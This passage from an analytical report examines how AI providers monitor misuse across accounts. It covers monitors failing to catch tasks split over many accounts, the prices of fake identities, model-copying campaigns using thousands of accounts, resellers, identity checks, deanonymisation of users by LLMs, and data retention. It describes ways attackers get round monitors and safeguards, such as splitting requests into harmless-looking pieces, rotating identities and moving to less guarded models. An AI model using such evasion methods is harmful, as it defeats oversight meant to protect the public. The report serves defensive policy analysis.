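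The monitors were mostly good at recognising what people were asking for. Five of the eight had an AUC of 0.97 or higher (1 is perfect) at telling requests for one of the pieces from general traffic. But the monitors could hardly tell an attacker's request from a matched one. Across 1,381 settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the median monitor refused attackers' requests only 1.03 times as often as matched ones.

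However, some of the monitors were poorly set up. Four relied on a very small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests began with a background passage longer than that, so the model never reached the question. The researchers had also cut TwinGate's input to 64 tokens, although the typical request ran to more than 1,300. After they corrected this, TwinGate became better at recognising the pieces, but its acceptable settings still blocked nothing. The scores of individual monitors are therefore a weak guide to what a large provider could build with today's models. These problems don't affect the calculated limit, which assumes an ideal monitor that reads every request perfectly. Under the 1% cap, that monitor still leaves a worst-task rate of about 94%.

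### Why earlier tests looked better

Earlier tests of content monitors rarely included innocent people who wanted the same things as the attacker. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among the records of coding and web agents. For TwinGate, Sun and colleagues took the harmless requests from general collections of instructions and removed near-duplicates. In traffic like that, a monitor can do well by detecting requests on unusual subjects. The monitors in the new test could do that too, but they failed to tell apart people who ask for the same thing, an ability the earlier tests had hardly examined.

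The TwinGate paper's proof is compatible with the previous one, although the two seem to conflict. It assumes that requests serving one harmful goal lie within a limited region of the embedding space. To avoid detection, each of the attacker's requests must keep a minimum distance from all the others, so only so many can fit. This limits how many requests an attacker can get through, but not how many innocent people have requests in the same region.

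*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also reports that stateful monitors beat stateless ones on split tasks. The benchmark reuses split requests from the study that first found this, so it confirms which type does better, but not by how much.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, also concludes that a monitor can spot an attempt to copy a model through many accounts only when those accounts look more unusual, as a group, than any innocent group active that week. The study's monitor looked for groups of accounts in WildChat whose questions were unusually coordinated. But ordinary users can look coordinated too. A homework deadline leads hundreds of students to ask about the same problem, and a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks just like someone copying it.

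Khilar bounds how often a monitor can catch a campaign that looks exactly like an innocent group. If such an innocent group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. For example, if the innocent group appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 5%.

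Crude copying campaigns don't look like ordinary users, and Khilar's monitors caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the copying accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in those tests. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive, and on a large service the share would be far smaller. However, the campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% of what an undisguised campaign did. Looking ordinary is much easier for the swindler, who needs only four answers, than for a copying campaign, which needs thousands of useful answers to questions that look ordinary.

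The studies also count wrong refusals differently. Brown and colleagues divide them by all harmless conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues divide them by the matched requests alone. If one request in a thousand is a matched one, refusing 17.54% of them adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the refusal rate across the whole service. In one of the paper's traffic mixes, where matched requests are rarer still, the policy with exact information and a single record would stop every attack while refusing about 0.016% of innocent traffic. This rate is low, but the refusals fall on the same few people, such as security engineers whose daily work resembles hacking. Many people would accept this for pieces of a biological weapon that hardly anyone else needs. It would be much harder to accept for letters, translations and banking questions, where it would affect a large part of the service's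 users.

### What the result depends on

Sun and colleagues designed their test to make the attacker's requests as hard as possible to tell from innocent ones. All the tasks are programming tasks, and most of the matched innocent requests are rewritten versions of the attacker's. Real strangers might resemble an attacker much less. For instance, an intruder who splits up an attack on one hospital's network has to ask about that hospital's machines, and few other people do. Public chat logs don't show who combines answers, so nobody outside the providers can measure how common matched requests are, and even the providers may find it hard.

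The main evaluation is also small, covering 21 tasks, most of them of types used to train or calibrate the monitors. The pieces all came from DeepSeek's commercial service on one day in July 2026.

The paper's model also assumes that the attacker can get new identities for free and that the provider learns nothing about what happens to its answers. Sun and colleagues list several measures that would change these conditions, so that the paper's limits would no longer apply. The most direct is reliable linkage. For comparison, they included a monitor that was given the identity of whoever combines the answers, and it stopped every attack and refused no innocent requests. Khilar found that partial linkage also helps a lot. Starting from 30% of the accounts in a copying campaign, the method recovered 96% to 100% of them, though it relied on knowing the campaign's size and on thresholds set with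 hindsight.

If each new identity requires a fee or a wait, so does each extra attempt, and the rule that refuses unfamiliar accounts becomes harder to gradually weaken. The limits apply in full only if the attacker can keep returning under new identities.

Anonymous credentials can also supply the missing information if they give each person only one pseudonym within a given scope. The ideal monitor can then link the swindler's four requests to each other, which is all it needs. With unlinkable tokens, it would be no better able to tell the two worlds apart than before.

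A provider can also control how people use the answers. If an agent has to work inside the provider's sandbox, the provider can observe the pieces being combined. The provider could require proof of permission before the agent scans a company's network. These controls suit hacking tasks, in which the agent carries out much of the attack itself, but they don't stop the swindler from copying a letter to tenants into his own email.

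## How much does a new identity cost an attacker?

If each new identity has a price, an attacker has to weigh that price against the value of the task. A provider that can group requests by account then doesn't need to make false identities impossible, as long as they cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

### The price of twenty accounts

Let m be the number of identities a task needs, c the cost of each, and V what the finished task is worth to the attacker. An attacker who cares only about money gives up when

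m · c > V

The provider's monitor partly determines m. Suppose a task takes 60 suspicious requests and the monitor detects a pattern once an account has sent four of them. An attacker who stops at three per account needs 20 accounts. If the monitor detected a pattern at two requests, the attacker could send only one per account and would need 60 accounts.

Some real prices are available for c, the cost of a new identity. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past the text-message check at sign-up. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* study behind the index, covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. These averages cover online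 platforms in general, and prices for AI services may differ.

An identity that passes a biometric check costs more than a phone number. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that traders sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30, for use with Worldcoin, the project behind World ID. The table uses $30 as an illustrative price for this kind of identity.

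| Price per identity | 4 identities (the rent swindler) | 20 identities | 24,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (US phone check) | $1.04 | $5.20 | $6,240 |
| $4.93 (Japanese phone check) | $19.72 | $98.60 | $118,320 |
| $30 (illustrative biometric check) | $120 | $600 | $720,000 |

Twenty identities cost $5.20 at $0.26 each and $600 at $30 each. The higher price would put off somebody who wants $100 of free usage but would hardly matter to a gang extorting a company. The swindler would pay $120, probably less than one tenant's monthly rent.

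The table leaves out several costs. Besides a phone number, an account needs an email address and often a means of payment. If the provider compares devices, cards and network addresses, the attacker needs a new one of each for every account, so c is the cost of an account that the provider can't link to the others. Some accounts also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a provider bans a share b of the accounts before the attacker has finished using them, the attacker has to buy m/(1 − b) of them, or 40 instead of 20 when b is one half.

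Attackers can lower their cost per task by reusing the same accounts. Vendors can also spread their costs, since one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, according to Anton Dek, who co-led the study. Attackers can also buy accounts in the cheapest country because, as the Cambridge researchers point out, someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it in another. High Japanese prices therefore protect a provider only if it refuses cheaper foreign numbers, which would shut out honest people in those countries.

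### Fake sign-ups at AI companies

People who abuse free trials evidently think a new account is worth the effort of opening it. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch, May 2026), published by the payments company Stripe, estimates that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network are linked to multi-account abuse. It defines this as one fraudulent actor opening several accounts, for instance to reuse promotional offers or spread the use of stolen cards.

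The figure is less certain than it seems. On a product page, Stripe gives one in six as the share of registrations from bad actors it already knows, which is a different quantity. In Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, a Stripe speaker says multi-account abusers make up about 7% of AI sign-ups. Stripe sells software that blocks such accounts, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Even 7% would be a lot, though, and the problem seems to be growing. Stripe told Fortune (2026) that free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months.

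Most of these people presumably want free computing, and few will be splitting up a dangerous task, but their behaviour is still evidence about c. Qian lists bulk registration for a $5 sign-up credit among the ways resellers get cheap access to Claude. Resellers would lose money on this if each account cost them more than $5, unless they had another use for the account. So an ordinary account probably costs bulk registrants a few dollars at most.

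Linking accounts can make a new identity more expensive without a passport check. Stripe's software compares a new account's device, network address and email domain with earlier abuse at other businesses, and Bakouch reports that the voice company ElevenLabs used it to block 2,000 people a day from abusing its free tier. An abuser then needs a device and connection that no business using the software has flagged. But Stripe can do this only because it collects data about people across all those businesses.

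### Copying campaigns and their pools of accounts

Campaigns to copy a model should be the easiest misuse to make unaffordable, because they need so many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of trying to copy Claude through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. If every account had cost $30, the identities would have added 4.5 cents to each exchange. At the US phone price, they would have added 0.04 cents.

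Anthropic banned accounts, and the resellers behind them opened new ones. The company also tightened checks on the educational, start-up and security-research accounts that fraudsters exploited most often, but the copying continued. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.

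Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day for each. It came from two main pools. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Replacing the whole banned pool at $30 an account would have cost about $150,000, a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size to spend on improving its AI models.

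Other companies used fewer accounts. Zhipu rotated through 273 in ten days, and Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, so Moonshot's accounts would have been harder to notice individually than Alibaba's.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they leave out any campaign it missed. If accurate, they are evidence against the idea that a moderate price per account protects a provider, because the copiers kept paying for thousands of accounts, and someone splitting a task across accounts may need only a handful.

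Banning many accounts together may still raise the copiers' costs. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them individually. The organisation then loses all its accounts at once and has less chance to learn what gave each one away.

### Renting access from a reseller

An attacker who doesn't want to open accounts can pay somebody who already has them. Qian describes a trade in China in which "transfer stations" forward customers' requests to American models and sell access at as little as 10% of the official price. Some people in the trade collect accounts, others run the forwarding software, and others sell to the public. If a provider bans an account, the suppliers can replace it within hours.

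Most of the resellers' customers seem to be students, researchers and programmers who can't buy Claude where they live. An attacker among them pays almost nothing for identities, because the reseller has already paid for the accounts and spreads the expense over all its customers. According to Anthropic's September report, the fraudsters behind a network of fake dating apps obtained Claude this way and used it for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

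Unofficial resale of access to commercial language models is well established. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 92 projects that called these models in papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. The code for 21 of them used at least one unofficial reseller. By tracing the resellers' addresses to other projects, they identified 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity ran 15 of the 17.

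It is harder to establish why access is so cheap. Qian relies partly on informal conversations and could not determine how much of the supply comes from stolen cards. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that also found resellers using free trials and, in some cases, stolen cards. Qian says some operators are said to make their profit by selling customers' conversations. This would explain prices below cost, but nobody has shown how common it is. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors.

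An attacker who rents access risks having the reseller read everything and perhaps sell it or use it for blackmail. The reseller may also supply a different model from the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model by its answers. On medical exam questions, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right, against roughly 37% for what the three resellers sold under that name. An attacker who needs a strong model for a difficult hack may therefore get a weaker one than they paid for.

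Buyers of single accounts run similar risks. Okta found a seller who asked $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. Buyers who pay the listed price therefore don't always get a working identity, and newcomers without reliable contacts may pay much more for each working identity than professionals do.

When an attacker uses a stolen account, the victim pays. The extortionists who used a company's stolen API key for three weeks didn't have to pass a sign-up check. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived access tokens, because anyone who copies a permanent key can resell it. To make mass registration expensive, it also recommends that AI companies require passkeys (login credentials tied to a device) at sign-up. Okta, which sells login software, admits that passkeys won't stop a determined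 person from opening an account by hand.

### How much an identity check adds

The Cambridge prices offer some evidence that identity checks raise the cost of a new identity. A Japanese verification cost about 19 times as much as an American one, and an Australian one, at $3.24, cost about 12 times as much. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ID rules from the cost of the cards, and even the Japanese price was under $5.

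A check by the AI provider, with a document and a live selfie, should add more to the attacker's cost. Anthropic began to require one from some users in April 2026, yet Alibaba's campaign ran at enormous volume from May to July. Because only some users were checked, this is weak evidence of what a universal check would achieve. Anthropic bans suspicious accounts that don't complete the check, but it hasn't published how many of them fail it or how many of their owners come back.

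Attackers can try to get past identity checks with forgeries or real people. Bakouch writes that fraudsters use generative AI to make identities and documents good enough to pass many platforms' checks, and Qian reports that forged IDs and imitated faces can also pass them. Neither gives a success rate, and a company that sells fraud protection has reason to stress the danger. Qian also reports that where forgery fails, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the check in person.

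Recruiting people is slower than generating documents. If a provider allows only one account per document, as OpenAI currently does, an operator who wants thousands of accounts there needs thousands of recruits. The price per recruit would probably rise as the operator needed more. Prices for fake accounts respond to demand. They rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections. The rent swindler needs only four recruits, though, and might find them among his friends.

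Qian warns that buyers can also reuse recruited people's faces to open bank accounts for fraud, and that those people may then be held legally responsible. Stricter checks could therefore make AI services safer while giving criminals more reason to collect images of poor people's faces.

### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

Some dangerous users do not weigh the price of another account and need only one. On 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

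OpenAI had banned her in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the staff who reviewed her account had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, including people banned for violent content, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. The company found the account only after the police had published her name. O'Leary doesn't explain how the name led to the account, when she opened it or what it contained. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the second account let her get around the ban.

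Supporters of identity checks can point out that OpenAI used a name to find what its automated system had missed. If OpenAI had required a passport in June 2025 and compared later sign-ups with its list of banned people, she would have needed somebody else's document to return. A teenager acting alone might not have found one, even if professionals can buy a face for $30. An anonymous credential with one pseudonym per person would have had the same effect if OpenAI had required one from everybody.

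It is less clear that recognising her would have prevented the attack. Even if OpenAI had blocked the second account, she could still have carried out the shooting, perhaps after using another chatbot. Police might have intervened if OpenAI had contacted them about the first account. British Columbia sued the company in September for not doing so, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). Chiang reports 30 other new lawsuits from staff and people who were students at the school, in addition to seven from victims' families.

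In the letter, O'Leary promises changes on both points. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It would now refer the June 2025 account. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to regularly review the thresholds at which its automated systems raise an alarm. The letter doesn't mention identity checks.

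### What an attacker can use instead

An attacker who finds accounts too expensive can turn to an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anybody download and run it. The best of these are some months behind the best closed models. If W is what the attacker could gain without the provider's model, the condition becomes

m · c > V − W

Suppose an extortionist expects to make $50,000 with a closed model and $45,000 with an open one. The closed model is then worth an extra $5,000 to him. If he needed twenty identities at $300 each, the $6,000 cost would push him to the open model, where he would still make $45,000. When attackers can easily replace a provider's model, it is easier to deter them from using it, but doing so prevents less harm.

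The rent swindler is close to the extreme case. Expensive identities might delay him by only an afternoon, because an open model can write his letter, translate it and produce a short spreadsheet program, and a search engine can answer the question about recalled payments.

The closed model is worth more to an attacker when the hacking is difficult. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues (2026), the model that planned the attack needed a stronger one to make any progress. A provider that keeps such an attacker out denies him a capability he can't yet get elsewhere, though open models are likely to reach the same level within months. That may be long enough to repair a known software flaw, but preparing for a new biological weapon would probably take much longer.

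Attackers also move between closed providers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This suggests that if one provider had a strict identity check, determined users would mostly move to a provider with a looser one. A check required by all the leading companies would be harder to avoid.

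Apart from one copying campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its stronger Mythos models among the cases in its September report. The company credits its safeguards for the absence of malicious hacking, but criminals may also have been content with older models. The other cases, including espionage and large-scale extortion, involved models that open-weight developers may soon match or have already matched.

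Copying campaigns can help competitors catch up with the provider whose model they copy. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers became more capable of dangerous work in biology and hacking, even when few of those answers concerned either subject. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that releasing them openly would spread the danger. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing such copying, and it hasn't shown how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying. But if its argument is right, limiting mass accounts also helps keep a provider's other controls useful for longer.

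When someone is planning violence alone, a closed provider's main contribution may be the chance to notice it. A downloaded model can be used without an account, and no provider sees the conversations. If a strict identity check had led the Tumbler Ridge shooter to use a downloaded model before June 2025, OpenAI would have had no conversation to flag.

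## How much do linked records reveal, and to whom?

Every method of linking accounts leaves a provider with records about people who have done nothing wrong. In August 2006 the internet company AOL accidentally showed how much such records can reveal. To help researchers, it published about twenty million searches that more than 650,000 users had made over three months. AOL had replaced each name with a number, so researchers could see which searches came from the same person without being told who it was.

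User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people surnamed Arnold. Within days, New York Times reporters used a phone book to trace the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived there. When they read her some of them, she replied, "Those are my searches", according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*. AOL soon withdrew the file, but people had already copied it.

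AOL's numbers worked much like scoped pseudonyms, and Arnold's searches identified her because they were all under one number. Many people might look for a landscaper in Lilburn, but few of them would also look up several people with the surname Arnold.

The file held about 31 searches per user on average, close to the 30 requests per account that the 2025 monitor by Brown and colleagues keeps. Arnold had made hundreds of searches, so the average user would have been harder to find. But people usually reveal more in one chatbot message than in one search.

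### Recognising a writer across conversations

Someone who wants to avoid building up such a file can use a chatbot without logging in, or open separate accounts for separate subjects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Chatbot Knows It’s You*, tested whether a program can match the conversations anyway. They took ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, which gives each user a scrambled identifier, and kept users with at least two conversations of four or more turns. This left 1,755 conversations from 442 users. The program had to judge whether two conversations came from the same person, using four kinds of evidence:

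- **Content**, compared with an embedding model trained to recognise authors.
- **Style**, such as punctuation, vocabulary and habitual misspellings.
- **Interaction**, such as the time of day, the gaps between messages and how often the user pastes the model's answers back in.
- **Personality**, meaning rough scores for five traits such as extraversion. These don't have to be accurate, only stable for the same person.

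A separate classifier turns each kind of evidence into a probability that the two users are the same. The program gives the average of the four less weight when they disagree:

w = exp(−2σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the four probabilities. If all four are equal, w is 1, and if σ is 0.35, w falls to about 0.5. The program then combines this weighted average with the output of a fifth classifier that uses all the evidence at once.

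The table shows the AUC, the probability that the program scores a pair of conversations from one person above a pair from two people. In the hardest test, the two conversations from the same person were always about different subjects, such as finance and cooking.

| Evidence used | Random pairs | Strangers discussing the same subject | Same person discussing different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
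| User's messages, full method | 98.2% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| Model's replies only, full method | 97.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| User's messages, simple comparison of letter sequences | 90.1% | 78.3% | 70.2% |

The replies reveal so much because they reflect how the person asks and models tend to adopt a user's style. A provider that deleted users' questions and kept only the answers would therefore still hold linkable records.

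An AUC of 92.1% is not high enough to find one person among the users of a large service by writing style. If someone has two accounts, on average about 8% of strangers' accounts would look more similar to the first than the second does. On a service with 100 million accounts, that is nearly eight million. Writing style would be more useful to a provider that already knows two accounts share a home connection and wants to know whether they belong to one person or to flatmates. It would also help a thief or a jealous husband who has only a few candidates in mind.

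The test was small, with only 68 people in the hardest version. Wang and colleagues also left out short conversations because they contained almost no usable signal. Creative writing and role-play were the easiest to match, while technical help and legal questions were among the hardest because people write about such matters in similar ways. The rent swindler, who sends one businesslike request per session, would be very hard to recognise this way. Someone who confides in a chatbot at length would be much easier to recognise, so the technique works best on people whose accounts a misuse monitor has little reason to link.

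### Putting a name to an account

Matching two accounts doesn't by itself reveal who owns them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the owner. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each person had posted and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

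For a larger experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts.

1. A model extracts facts that could help identify someone, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. The program turns these facts into an embedding and finds the 100 most similar accounts.
3. One model picks the likeliest account, and a stronger model checks the choice.
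4. The stronger model states its confidence, and the attacker keeps only the matches above a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold for 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the matches the program returned were right. Its recall, here the share of people it matched correctly, was 68.3% when it searched 1,000 accounts and 55.2% when it searched 89,000. An older method, based on an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, had a recall of about 0.1% at the same precision. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that the program's recall would be about 27% among 100 million accounts, but that is more than a thousand times as many accounts as they tested.

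People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably made them easier to find. People are also much easier to match when they have written more. In a test on Reddit users' posts about films, the program split each person's posts into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

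An attacker also has to know when to give up, because many accounts will have no counterpart in the records being searched. If π is the share that do, then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the program correctly matches 50% of the people who have a counterpart, wrongly matches 5% of them, and also returns a match for 5% of the people who have none. If everyone has a counterpart, precision (the share of returned matches that are correct) is 91%, but if only one person in a hundred does, it falls to 9%. The attacker can compensate by raising the threshold for a match, but will then find fewer people. The researchers estimated that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a counterpart, the attack could still find about 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision.

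The test closest to a chatbot service used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of an AI model interviewing 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had described past research. They judge that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they couldn't fully verify this.

Li had earlier identified six scientists in the same collection by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks to get past a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can prevent people from misusing models to identify strangers this way, since summarising a profile, searching for similar ones and ranking them are all ordinary requests.

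### What separate accounts and pseudonyms protect

These results weaken the common reassurance that a provider doesn't know its users' names. A woman might use one account for work and another, with a different email address, for questions about her health. If she mentions her town, profession and children's ages in both, someone who stole the records could match the two accounts and perhaps find her name.

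The same applies to anonymous credentials, since hiding the connection between pseudonyms 8C41 and E07B doesn't hide what the person writes under them. Changing the pseudonym every year may not help much either. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, leaving out a year in between. With 10,000 later sets to search, their program correctly matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. These users had written a lot, often hundreds of comments. A new pseudonym would give much more protection to someone who sends a chatbot a few short requests a month.

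A provider could use the same techniques to recognise banned users who return. It would have to extract personal facts from everyone's conversations, which seems more intrusive than asking for a passport. It would also probably miss the swindler, whose letters and spreadsheets contain little about him.

### How long providers keep chats

The harm a thief can do depends on how much data the provider still has. These are the published retention periods at the two companies whose safeguards this report mentions most often.

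| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Saved personal chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Chats flagged as misuse | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 | Deletion may take longer where security or the law requires it |
| Business requests kept for monitoring | At least 30 days for the strongest models, by default | Up to 30 days by default for the API |

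According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if a user allows training. The interviews with scientists show why removing names may not be enough to protect people. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule also doesn't apply to chats the company has already separated from the user's account, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats don't stay in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

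Anthropic can keep a flagged chat's safety score for five years after deleting the text. Suppose a crime novelist asks how a poison works, and an automated system wrongly flags the chat. In the sixth year, the company may still have a score that counts against her, but nobody could read the chat to learn that she was writing a novel. If a provider uses old scores to judge new requests, deleting the score along with the text would be fairer.

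Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for misuse detection with Claude Fable 5 and has applied it to later models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to its *Covered Models*. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor can recognise this pattern only if it has the earlier attempts.

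By default, the company's staff can't read these stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in some cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and a log they can't alter records each access. The log makes it harder for a curious employee to go unnoticed, but it wouldn't deter a thief who got past the access controls.

The retention requirement has exceptions. Until Anthropic's system for storing logs in customers' own cloud accounts is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models in their internal applications with no retention, though Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement. AWS says customers who use the models through its cloud service must let Amazon review their content, which it treats as a lower level of access than sharing content with the model's developer. Anthropic, Amazon or the customer may therefore hold the same request, depending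 on how the customer buys access. Personal users don't have these choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero-retention option has never covered consumer plans.

### Files of passports and faces

An identity check creates a different kind of record, which can include a person's documents and selfies. Anthropic doesn't say on its help page how long Persona, the company that carries out its checks, may keep them. It also lets Persona use them to improve its fraud prevention.

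Keeping identity documents with a contractor separates them from the chats, but contractors can be hacked too. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers had breached a customer support contractor and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their identity documents exposed. Many had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. A few months earlier, attackers took about 13,000 selfies and photos of identity documents from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, although Tea had told users that it deleted verification photos after checking them.

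In February 2026 security researchers reported finding almost 2,500 files of Persona's interface code openly readable on a server intended for US government use. The code listed 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of faces with watchlists. Unlike the Discord incident, this one exposed program code rather than users' documents. But it showed that Persona's software could do much more than compare a selfie with a passport, which few people who photograph their passport for a chatbot would expect.

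A stolen passport scan doesn't reveal what its owner asked a chatbot, but it helps fraudsters pass other companies' identity checks. A large leak may therefore make false identities cheaper for the people those checks are meant to stop.

### What each approach leaves behind

The four linking methods produce records that different organisations hold and that would harm people in different ways if they leaked.

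| Record | Who holds it | How long it has to last | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content index | The provider, or a business customer that stores its own logs | About an hour of traffic in the TwinGate test, 30 days under current business rules | The text of suspicious requests, or embeddings that hint at their subjects |
| Device graph | The provider, and sometimes a fraud-prevention company such as Stripe | As long as the provider wants to recognise a banned user | A map of which accounts share homes, offices, machines and cards |
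| ID file | Usually a specialist such as Persona, with access for the provider | Until the check and any appeal are over, or longer if the provider wants to stop one person verifying twice | Documents and faces, and the fact that these people use the service |
| Scoped pseudonym | The provider holds the number, and the issuer knows whom it has checked | The length of the period, or of a ban | From the provider, chats under a number. From the issuer, names without chats |

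The device graph contains no conversations, yet it could be the most damaging record for someone who deliberately keeps two accounts apart. If the woman with the health questions uses one laptop for both accounts, the graph links them directly, so the thief doesn't need a language model to compare her writing. The graph may also link her to the people she lives with.

An insider may be able to combine records that a thief would have to steal separately. Employees who handle appeals against failed identity checks can view passports, and those who review flagged chats can read conversations. A provider can give these jobs to different people and log what they view, but the information that connects a passport to a conversation still exists. With a scoped pseudonym, neither the provider nor the issuer has that information, unless the provider also stores the name on a payment card. This helps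 people who reveal little about themselves, but it adds little protection for someone whose chats mention her employer, her street and her daughter's school if a thief obtains the text.

Most of what a thief could learn about a personal user is in the saved chats, not in these four records. Both companies keep those chats until the user deletes them, because people like to return to old conversations. A monitor that needs thirty requests, or thirty days of them, therefore adds little text to what the provider already has. It does add a judgement about which chats look suspicious and, if it links accounts, a connection between chats that the same person had meant to keep separate.

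## How many ordinary users are wrongly flagged or shut out

Ordinary users vastly outnumber people who misuse a service, so even a good monitor will mostly flag honest people. In the heavier traffic of their 2026 test, Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of misuse campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. If a service handled one million ordinary conversations and ten misuse campaigns, a monitor with those rates would catch six or seven of the campaigns and refuse 14,700 ordinary conversations, so only about one alert in 2,200 would be right.

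The general rule is

odds that an alert is right = (campaigns / ordinary conversations) × (recall / false positive rate)

An alert from this monitor raises the odds of misuse about 45-fold (65.8 / 1.47), but those odds started at one in 100,000. If the false positive rate were 0.2%, with the same recall, the monitor would refuse 2,000 of every million ordinary conversations, and about one alert in 300 would be right. For half the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 150,000.

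These figures are based on one alert per campaign. If each campaign that the monitor caught set off ten alerts, about one alert in 220 would be correct at the 1.47% rate. The figure of ten campaigns per million is also invented, and only the providers could estimate the real one.

A wrong refusal does most people little harm, since they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a wrong ban can deprive them of years of saved work and a service their job depends on. A provider can therefore tolerate many more mistakes from a monitor that blocks single answers than from one that closes accounts.

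### What a second review costs

The 1.47% remains after a language model has reviewed the suspicious requests. Suppose a second reviewer, either a person or a stronger model, correctly confirms 90% of the real campaigns and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary conversations. That leaves about six campaigns and 147 ordinary conversations, so one accusation in 26 is right. A third, equally accurate reviewer would leave about five campaigns and one or two ordinary conversations.

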